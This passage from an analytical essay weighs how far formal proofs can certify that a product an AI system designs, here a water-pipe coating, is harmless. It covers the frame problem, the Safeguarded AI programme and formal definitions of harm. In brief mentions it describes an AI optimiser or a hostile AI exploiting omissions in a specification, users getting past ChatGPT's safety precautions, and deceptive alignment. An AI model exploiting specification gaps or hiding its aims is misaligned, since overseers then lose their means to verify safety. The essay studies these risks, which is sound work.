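| 2 days | 1, passes | 8, passes | 12, rejected |
| 14 days | 7, passes | 56, rejected | 84, rejected |

If some families go away for a fortnight, only the bottom row covers all the real cases. The company then has to give up recipes B and C, which might be harmless in nearly every home, and recipe A may cost far more or stop less corrosion. Safety margins also multiply. If a prediction is the product of five uncertain quantities and the engineers double each of them, the result is 32 times as high. With a sufficiently pessimistic model, every recipe fails, which isn't safe either because the bare pipes go on corroding and releasing metal.

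The company can sometimes make a recipe pass by changing the pipes instead of the model. If it installs valves that flush any pipe after water has stood in it for two days, two days becomes a true upper limit on how long water stands, and recipe B passes.

A higher estimate is not always the cautious one. Too little disinfectant lets bacteria grow, and too much can attack the pipe and form harmful by-products, so the model has to allow every disinfectant level that might occur.

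The same approach can correct the engineers' axiom about bacteria. Their old version implied that lining a pipe never leads to bacteria, simply because nobody had listed it as a cause. A cautious engineer could write this instead:

colonised(w, result(a, s)) → a = admit-river-water(w) ∨ (colonised(w, s) ∧ a ≠ chlorinate(w)) ∨ ∃c (a = line(w, c) ∧ ¬tested(c))

Here tested(c) means that a laboratory has found that bacteria do not grow on coating c. The arrow now points only one way, so the conditions on the right *may* lead to bacteria but don't have to. Lining a pipe with an untested coating is one of these conditions, so the gap in the engineers' knowledge, which previously helped a program prove that such a pipe stays free of bacteria, now makes that proof impossible.

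This is an improvement, and it requires only one extra clause. But every recipe that an AI system has just invented is untested, so the company has to wait for laboratory results each time. For bacteria, then, the method does little to replace slow trials with quick proofs. It also works only for harms that the vocabulary can express, since the engineer could not have written the axiom without the fluent colonised(w, s).

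### Bounds instead of certainty

The proponents do not promise certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability that a system violates its specification, and they use such limits to answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a design that meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

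(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the coating stays in use for twenty years and each step is a day, n is 7,300.

| Chance that the model is wrong on a given day | Guaranteed chance that the specification holds for 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.3 per cent |

A regulator could, for example, set a minimum for figures like these and ask where ε came from. That question is hard to answer for a new coating. If the engineers have left out bacteria, the model goes wrong in every pipe as soon as bacteria start to grow there. Engineers who had not thought of bacteria would not have allowed for this in ε, so the bound covers only the sources of error they considered.

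Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become powerful enough to endanger humanity by carrying out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be right about a system that tries to escape human control, but it doesn't apply to the coating, which could make people ill without any person or AI system planning or foreseeing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. In a world model, those assumptions are at least written down, so regulators and the public can dispute them. A company that lines one pipe and watches it for a year is also assuming that other pipes will behave like this one, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such assumptions fail when conditions change. This is all true, but a trial has one advantage over a model. Bacteria will grow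 on the test pipe even if nobody has written a rule about them, although somebody still has to check the pipe.

They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make physical things safer. But engineers could also study the bridges that had fallen, while a theory of a new material has no record of past failures to draw on.

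In addition to the proof, they recommend monitoring a system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup that can take over. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it has to pass verification again. A water company could adopt both ideas by sampling the pipes and renewing the approval every year. But nobody can switch off a coating, so if it fails verification the second time, a crew has to strip the pipes.

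Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that people can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world. He doubted that anyone could collect detailed enough data about something like a human body to prove much about what happens in it. He also argued that a proof about a physical system is of little use unless someone inspects that system.

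The two sides partly agree, since Dalrymple and colleagues offer guarantees only relative to a world model and grant, in a footnote about toxicity, that physics alone is not enough. They disagree about how useful a rough model is. For lead, a rough model is good enough if it errs on the cautious side, and chemists can say which side that is. They can even use the total amount of lead in the recipe as an upper limit, since the coating cannot release more than it contains. Dickson's objection is much stronger for bacteria, which multiply, so the starting amount sets no such limit, and for a new substance in the human body, where there may be no known limit either.

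### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple set out to put these ideas into practice through a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to have advanced AI control or advise on real physical operations under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind such a "gatekeeper".

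The programme has since changed course. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA saw less need to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a planned call for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software interacts with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main field of application. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Another ARIA call takes proposals quarterly, and the current cut-off is 31 October 2026.

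Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and he is now an adviser. Dalrymple said the programme moved to software because it needed results sooner and because people get feedback much faster in information technology. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reports that attempts to model physical systems had failed, so the change is not evidence against that part of the plan, but it does leave that part largely untested. The success Ammann cites is in software, where components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

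Her thesis still proposes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices later, and lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. For scientific models with uncertain causes, she suggests that people may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. That aim is realistic, but a model of a water pipe can be consistent and still leave out bacteria.

Ammann also expects the difficulty to move. When AI systems do most of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore wants tools that help people express what they know and reveal hidden assumptions. This takes a lot of work. In one of ARIA's earlier projects, on the supply of medicines, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the field before building its models.

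### Everything that a coating touches changes

None of this work yet tells the water company how to write a permission list for a pipe. It might try this one:

The rate of corrosion may fall, and nothing else may change.

No coating can meet the requirement that nothing else changes. Any coating narrows the pipe slightly, so the water flows a little faster. It also slows heat passing through the wall and releases traces of its ingredients into the water. A program can meet the requirement exactly, because a memory cell either still contains 2 or it does not.

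The sentence also leaves open what to compare the lined pipe with. Water changes in a bare pipe too, since the metal corrodes. Ammann's thesis mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Here that means comparing each lined pipe with the same pipe left bare. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the old pipe. A coating that releases a little lead would count as an improvement in a lead pipe and as a harm in a plastic one.

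The engineers could next allow small changes. Let V be the set of quantities they consider and M the set that may change freely. For every quantity v that is in V but not in M, they require

|v with the coating − v without it| ≤ εᵥ

where εᵥ is the largest change in v that they will accept. When programmers write a frame condition, the machine has already fixed V, which is the set of memory cells, and every εᵥ is zero. They choose only M. The water company's engineers have to choose all three.

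The engineers could not use one small tolerance for everything. A change of one milligram per litre is trivial for calcium, but it is a hundred times the limit for lead in the earlier example. For bacteria, the size of the initial change is a poor guide to the eventual one. If a single cell survives and the population doubles every day, there will be about a billion cells after thirty days. The tolerances therefore have to apply over the whole life of the coating, and whoever sets them has to know which changes matter to the people who drink the water. This is the problem of relevance again, and it means the engineers still have to write much of a harm specification.

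The permission list still has an advantage. Suppose the world model includes a fluent for bacteria, and a rule that they grow after the lining, but nobody at the company has noticed. An ordinary harm specification that doesn't mention bacteria lets the coating pass, whereas a permission list with a strict tolerance for every quantity that nobody has considered rejects it. The engineers will find the bacteria when they look into the rejection, though they will also have to look into some good coatings that fail for trivial reasons.

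If the model has no fluent for bacteria, the permission list does not rule out effects on them, because "nothing else" covers only the quantities in V. The list also makes the world model much harder to build. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. That is manageable when the specification limits five metals and the rate of corrosion, but a specification that forbids every change it does not permit makes every effect of the coating relevant, so the engineers have to model them all.

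Regulators use a more practical kind of permission list, which covers ingredients instead of changes. The European Union's Drinking Water Directive of 2020 provides for lists of the substances that manufacturers may use in materials that touch drinking water. A recipe has a finite number of ingredients, so a chemist can check that every one is on the list. But permitted ingredients may react with each other, and the list excludes any new substance that an AI system proposes until somebody has assessed it.

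In addition to these lists, the directive names several effects that the materials must not have, including enhancing microbial growth. A company that followed the directive would therefore have thought of bacteria. The directive presumably includes this effect because other people had run into bacteria before.

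## Does the difficulty carry over to harm specifications?

A company that makes a coating from familiar ingredients can learn what to forbid from the problems those ingredients have already caused. A material that an AI system has just invented has no such record, and the history of the frame problem suggests an argument against treating a proof certificate as sufficient evidence that the material is safe.

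### The argument in five steps

Say that an artifact is in *open use* if people other than its designers decide where and how to use it. The argument then runs:

1. A proof takes account of an effect only if the world model's vocabulary can express it and the model's rules can derive it.
2. To prove that an effect will not happen, the methods that solved the frame problem assume causal completeness.
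3. Nobody knows that this assumption is true of a new artifact in open use.
4. Some artifacts cause harms that are missing from the model.
5. So a proof that an artifact meets its harm specification does not establish that it is harmless.

Step 4 is about artifacts in general, so the harm specification for the water company's coating may still be complete. The conclusion is about what a certificate establishes, not whether a particular coating will hurt somebody.

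### Harms that nobody has named

A proof can cover a harm without naming it. The frame rule in separation logic, for example, protects the data of programs that nobody has written yet. Engineers could similarly try to prove that a coating loses no mass to the water. The proof would need only one fluent, and it would rule out poisoning by anything in the coating, including compounds that no chemist has studied.

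But showing that a coating loses no mass rules out only one route to harm. The coating in the story takes disinfectant out of the water, which it could do without losing mass. Another coating might shelter bacteria in its rough surface and exchange nothing with the water. Engineers who argue this way have to list the routes by which a coating can affect people. That list is far shorter than a list of harms, so the approach is worth trying, but it can have gaps, like seL4's list of channels through which a secret could leak. Real coatings also lose some mass, so the engineers would have to find out what the lost material contains.

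### When the list of causes is complete

Causal completeness is easy to achieve for some fluents. Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy lead, so any lead in the water came from the supply, the old pipe, the coating or the fittings. An engineer who lists everything that the water touches has listed every source. Step 2 therefore weakens a proof about lead only slightly. Bacteria multiply and disinfectant reacts with many substances, so the list of causes is longer for both. Even a model that deliberately overestimates effects needs a list that includes every real cause.

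Step 3 is more convincing for some artifacts than for others. It is weak for programs, because the definition of a programming language gives the effect of every command, and strong for drugs, because nobody has a complete list of what a new molecule can do in a human body. Coatings are in between. If a new recipe resembles coatings that chemists have already studied in water, it will probably behave like them. But the company asked an AI system for a recipe because it wanted something that existing coatings did not offer, and the more unusual the recipe, the less chemists can infer from the coatings they have studied.

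The company can also make the use less open-ended by flushing standing water, measuring the disinfectant and refusing to let other companies use the recipe. These measures answer step 3 well for as long as somebody keeps them up, but they are hardly possible for a product that anyone can buy and use at home.

### How a search finds the gaps

Somebody might accept all this and still doubt step 4, arguing that most unlisted effects are harmless. A new lining may slightly change the sound of water in the pipe, and no model needs to include that. If harmful omissions are rare, a proved coating is very likely to be safe.

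This is less reassuring than it would be if the AI system picked at random from the recipes that meet the specification, because the system searches for one that also scores well in other respects. If 1,000 recipes meet the specification and 20 of them feed bacteria, a random choice would go wrong 2 per cent of the time. But if the ingredients that feed bacteria are also unusually cheap, so that 6 of the 10 cheapest recipes contain them, a system that picks at random from those 10 would go wrong 60 per cent of the time, although nobody intended it to. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that researchers have already observed gaps in existing AI systems between what people specified and what they intended.

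The problem is worse if the AI system is hostile. Such a system could not get a false proof past a sound checker, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs. But it would look for a harm that the specification omits, however rare that harm was among ordinary recipes.

Tests do not establish harmlessness either, so the conclusion in step 5 is not a reason to prefer testing to proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

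### How harm specification differs from the frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes already knew that the telephone would stay where it was while p looked up the number, but they had no short way to write this down. Better notation would not have helped the water company's engineers, who could have written a limit on bacteria in one line but didn't know that they needed one. So the decades that logicians spent on the frame problem are little evidence of how hard it is to find out what a coating does.

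Finding out what the model left out is also a more familiar kind of work. A microbiologist with a test pipe may do it within weeks, whereas no experiment could have solved the frame problem. The company benefits from this difference if it runs the experiment.

Another difference puts the company at a disadvantage. Withdrawing a default conclusion, such as the prediction that people will cross a river in a boat that turns out to leak, leaves no harm to undo if nobody has set out. The company can withdraw a certificate just as easily, but that does not strip the pipes or cure anyone who drank the water. How much this matters depends on the artifact. A programmer can often send out a corrected program the same day. A manufacturer can recall a drug, but not the doses people have already taken, and nobody can recall a microbe once it has spread.

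Unlike persistence, harm also requires a judgement of value. We can check whether a lining is still intact after flushing without considering what anybody wants, but whether a change in the water harms people depends on what is good for them and on what they were entitled to expect.

### An exact definition of harm

Researchers have tried to make this judgement precise. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think a formal definition of harm is possible and increasingly necessary, because autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. They quote the philosopher Bradley, who instead wanted to replace the notion of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble".

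Their definition uses a *causal model*, which describes the world by variables. The model's *signature* lists the variables and the values that each can take. Its equations determine the value of each variable from the others, except for *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model. For the pipe, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations might be

disinfected = 1 − coated

colonised = 1 − disinfected

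ill = colonised

Here coated is 1 if the crew used the new coating and 0 if they left the pipe bare, and ill is 1 if the people who drink the water fall ill.

Beckers and colleagues say that one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- With the other event, the other outcome would have followed, perhaps while some further variables keep the values that they actually had.
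- The cause includes nothing superfluous.

The clause about keeping variables fixed deals with cases where the victims would have died anyway, such as when a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. In fact, the rebels killed nobody. If we keep that fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

Roughly, an event causes harm if it makes the outcome's utility lower than a *default* that people have set. For the pipe, let the default be the utility of staying well. The crew used the coating and people are ill. Setting coated to 0 makes disinfected 1, colonised 0 and ill 0. So using the coating rather than leaving the pipe bare made people ill. Being ill is worse than the default, so the definition correctly classifies the coating as causing harm.

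It gives a different answer in a different model. The engineers never thought of bacteria, so in their model people fall ill only if a metal exceeds its limit. No metal does, so nobody is ill in the model and the first condition fails. If the engineers then hear about the sick families, they might add an exogenous variable for illness from unknown sources. Now people are ill in the model, but they would have been ill with a bare pipe too, so the second condition fails.

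| Causal model | Are people ill? | Would they be ill with a bare pipe? | Does the coating harm them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes disinfectant and bacteria | yes | no | yes |
| allows only metals to cause illness | no | no | no |
| adds illness from unknown sources | yes | yes | no |

All three answers follow from the definition, but the bottom two are false of the real pipe. Beckers and colleagues are open about this dependence, since every causal model begins with a signature that somebody has written. Putting their definition into a harm specification would therefore not supply a missing variable.

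Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which values each variable can take. In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it would hit in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If the model only lets the car hit the fence or do nothing, the alternative was a much worse crash, and steering into the fence did not make Bob worse off. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If the modeller adds "alert Bob" as a possible action and accepts his claim, there was a better outcome to compare with. With a default of no injury, the car harmed him.

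Most of the value judgement lies in choosing the default. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia may agree about every fact and every cause, and differ only about the default. Beckers and colleagues rightly regard this as an advantage of their definition, because it lets people see what they are arguing about. The water company also has to choose a default. Suppose the old pipe put 8 micrograms of lead into each litre and the new coating puts in 4, while a more expensive plastic lining would have put in none. The coating has harmed people if they expect lead-free water, but not if they expect water like the old pipe's.

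Several other works extend or vary this approach. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) observes that a definition of harm alone does not show how to compare options, which requires weighing the severity of a harm against its probability and combining harms to different people. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's own internal model and assumes that experiments track the relevant utility. In the pipe example, somebody would therefore have to sample the water or keep records of illness. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that algorithms must reason about what would have happened otherwise to avoid harm reliably, but concedes that even an agent built to avoid harm can cause it if its model is wrong.

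### Certifying products without a complete list

Engineers certify aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices although nobody can list everything that might go wrong with them. They accept some risk and try to keep it below a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a *societal risk curve*, which gives the number of accidents of each size that society will accept per year. A regulator might allow a coating to make one household ill once in ten years and a whole town ill once in ten thousand years. Under such a rule, the company needs a sound estimate of the risk but does not have to show that the coating is harmless, so it can accept the five-step argument and still sell the coating.

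A trial can provide one without a list of causes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. "Probably" is rather weak here, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. If the company watches 300 lined pipes for a year and finds bacteria in none, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such pipes would grow bacteria within a year. To get the same confidence about 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 pipes.

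The test pipes must be typical, and somebody must test them for bacteria. The company could also compare illness in households with lined and unlined pipes. This would be slower and less precise, but it might detect harms that nobody had thought to test for. A trial also provides little evidence about what will happen if conditions change later. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

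Engineers can reach much lower figures by analysing the parts of a system, but then they need a list again. A *fault tree* sets out the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. Suppose a pipe has two safeguards, a disinfectant and a smooth coating that bacteria cannot cling to, and bacteria can grow only if both fail. If each fails in 1 pipe in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 pipe in 10,000. But suppose 1 pipe in 1,000 carries unusually warm water, which breaks down the disinfectant and roughens the coating. Even if each safeguard still fails in 1 pipe in 100 overall, both now fail in roughly 1 pipe in 900. An engineer who left warm water off the list would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten.

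Proofs and trials therefore complement each other. A proof can tightly bound the harms that the engineers know about, while a trial can bound, less tightly, all the harms that somebody would notice.

### Young's impossibility theorem

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) makes a stronger claim than the five-step argument. It argues that nobody can completely specify harm for any system where harm is "external" to the system's specifications. If this is right, the water company could not completely specify harm even with perfect knowledge of chemistry and biology.

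The argument uses information theory. Consider a large collection of possible outcomes, let O be whether an outcome is truly harmful, and let V be the specification's verdict on it. (Young uses a different letter for the specification.) The *entropy* H(O) measures in bits how uncertain we are about O before we learn the verdict, and H(O | V) how uncertain we still are afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information* between them:

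I(O; V) = H(O) − H(O | V)

Young's theorem is that a specification always captures less than all the information in the concept:

I(O; V) < H(O)

By the equation above, this is true exactly when H(O | V) is greater than zero, meaning the verdict leaves some doubt about whether the outcome is harmful. That is the definition of an incomplete specification, so the proof has to show that some doubt must remain, without assuming it.

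In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short conference summary of his research, Young (2025) says that the theorem follows from the data processing inequality and the externality of O. Under that inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its source, so V contains no more information about O than the description the verdict was derived from. But the theorem needs "less than", not just "no more than", so the stricter claim must come from externality. If "external" means that the specification does not determine what is harmful, the proof assumes its conclusion. If it means only that people define harm somewhere other than in the specification, the theorem is false.

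Noughts and crosses shows why. Suppose a program plays crosses, and the only harm is that noughts gets three in a row. The rulebook defines this harm, and the programmer did not write the rulebook, so the harm is external in the weaker sense. The specification lists the eight lines on the grid. It gives the same result as the rulebook for every finished game, so H(O | V) is zero and the specification is complete. If noughts wins 30 per cent of the games, H(O) and I(O; V) are both about 0.88 bits.

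Young restricts the theorem in the conference summary to concepts for which H(O) is greater than zero, and describes these as ambiguous or dependent on context. The game meets this condition because noughts wins some games and loses others, even though the result of each game is unambiguous.

A different condition does make the theorem true. Let X be the description of an outcome that the specification works from, and suppose that X does not settle whether the outcome is harmful, so that H(O | X) is greater than zero. If the verdict depends only on X, the data processing inequality gives

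I(O; V) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X) < H(O)

People may disagree about whether an outcome is harmful even when they know everything about it, as with euthanasia. Young probably has this case in mind, since he mentions how long medicine has struggled to define harm. Or X may leave out a relevant fact, such as whether there are bacteria in the pipe. In that case, the repaired theorem restates, in terms of bits of information, what Klassen and colleagues observed about a model with no fluent for the harm.

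Even the repaired theorem only shows that a specification cannot match harm exactly. A safe specification must reject everything harmful, but it can also reject harmless things. One that rejects every coating is safe, although its verdict gives no information about which coatings are harmful. Where people disagree about a harm, the company can forbid everything that any of them objects to, if enough good coatings remain, but this does not help with bacteria, which nobody has objected to yet.

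Young also proposes measuring the quality of a specification by the *safety-capability ratio*, I(O; V)/H(O). Suppose that in the game the author forgets the two diagonals, and that a third of noughts' wins are on a diagonal only. The ratio falls from 1 to about 0.51, which seems reasonable. However, a specification that gets every verdict backwards also scores 1, because anyone who learns its verdict can work out the truth. The ratio also does not depend on how serious the missed harms are.

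He suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree when they judge written cases. But everybody might read the engineers' description of the new coating and agree that it is harmless. The estimated entropy would then be zero, even though the bacteria would still grow.

Another paper by Young (2025), published in December, distinguishes deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share people's aims, from a gradual drift in its goals. It has replaced *What is Harm?* in the online archive where *What is Harm?* first appeared. The abstract of the conference summary still presents the theorem as showing that specification is "necessarily incomplete", but the later text says only that complete specification "may be impossible".

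His practical proposal does not depend on the theorem. He wants physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker responds only to the current. A coating can't have a cutoff like this, but the company can limit the damage in a similar way by lining only a few pipes at first and none that supply a hospital.

### Spizzirri's extended frame problem

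In *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, Spizzirri (2025) connects the frame problem to the specification of human values. He describes a "specification trap" with three parts. First, facts about what people do cannot establish what an AI system ought to do. Second, people's values conflict, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. Third, anyone who specifies values must also anticipate how those values will change as technology and society change, which he calls the *extended frame problem*. He concludes that complete specification of values appears impossible in principle.

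A small example shows what the extended frame problem adds. In the earlier calculation, recipe A put up to 7 micrograms of lead into a litre of water that had stood for a fortnight, and the limit was 10. Suppose that ten years after the lining, a regulator lowers the limit to 5. The proof is still valid, but people no longer accept the coating, even though it has not changed.

This difficulty is real, but it has little to do with the problem McCarthy and Hayes described. A logician can treat the limit as a fluent and write a successor state axiom in which only a regulator's decision changes it. The axiom can't be used to predict what regulators will decide, but for this harm the company doesn't need to predict that. The certificate proves a bound of 7, so anyone can compare it with the new limit and see that the coating fails. The company can also leave a margin at the start. A change in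 values is harder to deal with if people come to care about something that nobody calculated.

Spizzirri writes elsewhere in the paper that the extended problem is fundamentally about who decides what is relevant. This description is closer to Dennett's and Fodor's version of the frame problem, and it fits the coating example better because the engineers had to decide which fluents to include.

He revised his argument in 2026. He now describes the parts of the trap as vulnerabilities that grow as AI systems become more capable, and leaves open whether some undiscovered method could avoid them all. He no longer claims that fixed specifications are impossible, only that they are insufficient, and he grants that they are often adequate for systems that people use as tools. The revision makes the argument more plausible but less relevant to coatings, which do not learn, pursue goals or look for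 loopholes in their specifications.

However, the AI system that designs the coating may do so. In Spizzirri's account, a system that optimises against a fixed description of what people value finds outputs that the people who wrote it never considered, so the description no longer fits. He presents this as an instance of the extended frame problem. The same thing happens in the search among cheap recipes, and it is much of the reason step 4 is convincing.

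He thinks regular revision does not escape the trap, because each new version is another fixed target, only a fresher "dead snapshot". This is a serious worry for an AI system that changes its surroundings quickly, but an annual review may well be enough for a pipe, because the coating ages slowly and nothing in the pipe adapts to the specification. The company could add each newly discovered harm to the list before it asks for the next recipe.

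### What carries over from each problem

Of the three logical problems, the qualification problem is the closest to the water company's. McCarthy's rule was that people can cross in a boat if nothing is wrong with it. A claim that a coating is safe can take the same form:

coated(w, s) ∧ ¬ab(w, s) → safe(w, s)

If pipe w has the coating and nothing is abnormal about it, its water is safe to drink. The predicate ab now stands for every circumstance in which the coating could hurt somebody. The company can't list all of these, just as McCarthy couldn't list everything that might stop a boat.

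The philosophers' problem of relevance carries over too, because people have to choose a vocabulary before anyone can prove anything. The value judgement has no counterpart in the frame, ramification or qualification problem.

| Problem | Counterpart in harm specification | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame problem:** how to express briefly what an action leaves unchanged | how to prove that a design leaves everything people care about unharmed | Little of the original difficulty, because engineers can use the existing solutions. The assumption of causal completeness carries over in full, and it is much harder to justify for a new artifact. |
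| **Ramification problem:** how to represent the indirect effects of an action | harms that reach people through a chain of effects, such as bacteria that grow after a coating uses up disinfectant | About half. If every link is in the model, a program can derive the harm. If a link is missing, somebody has to discover it by experiment or observation. |
| **Qualification problem:** nobody can list every condition for an action to work as described | nobody can list every condition for an artifact to stay harmless | Nearly all. The company can make some conditions true by controlling how people use the artifact. For the rest it has to accept a risk, which trials can bound but not remove. |
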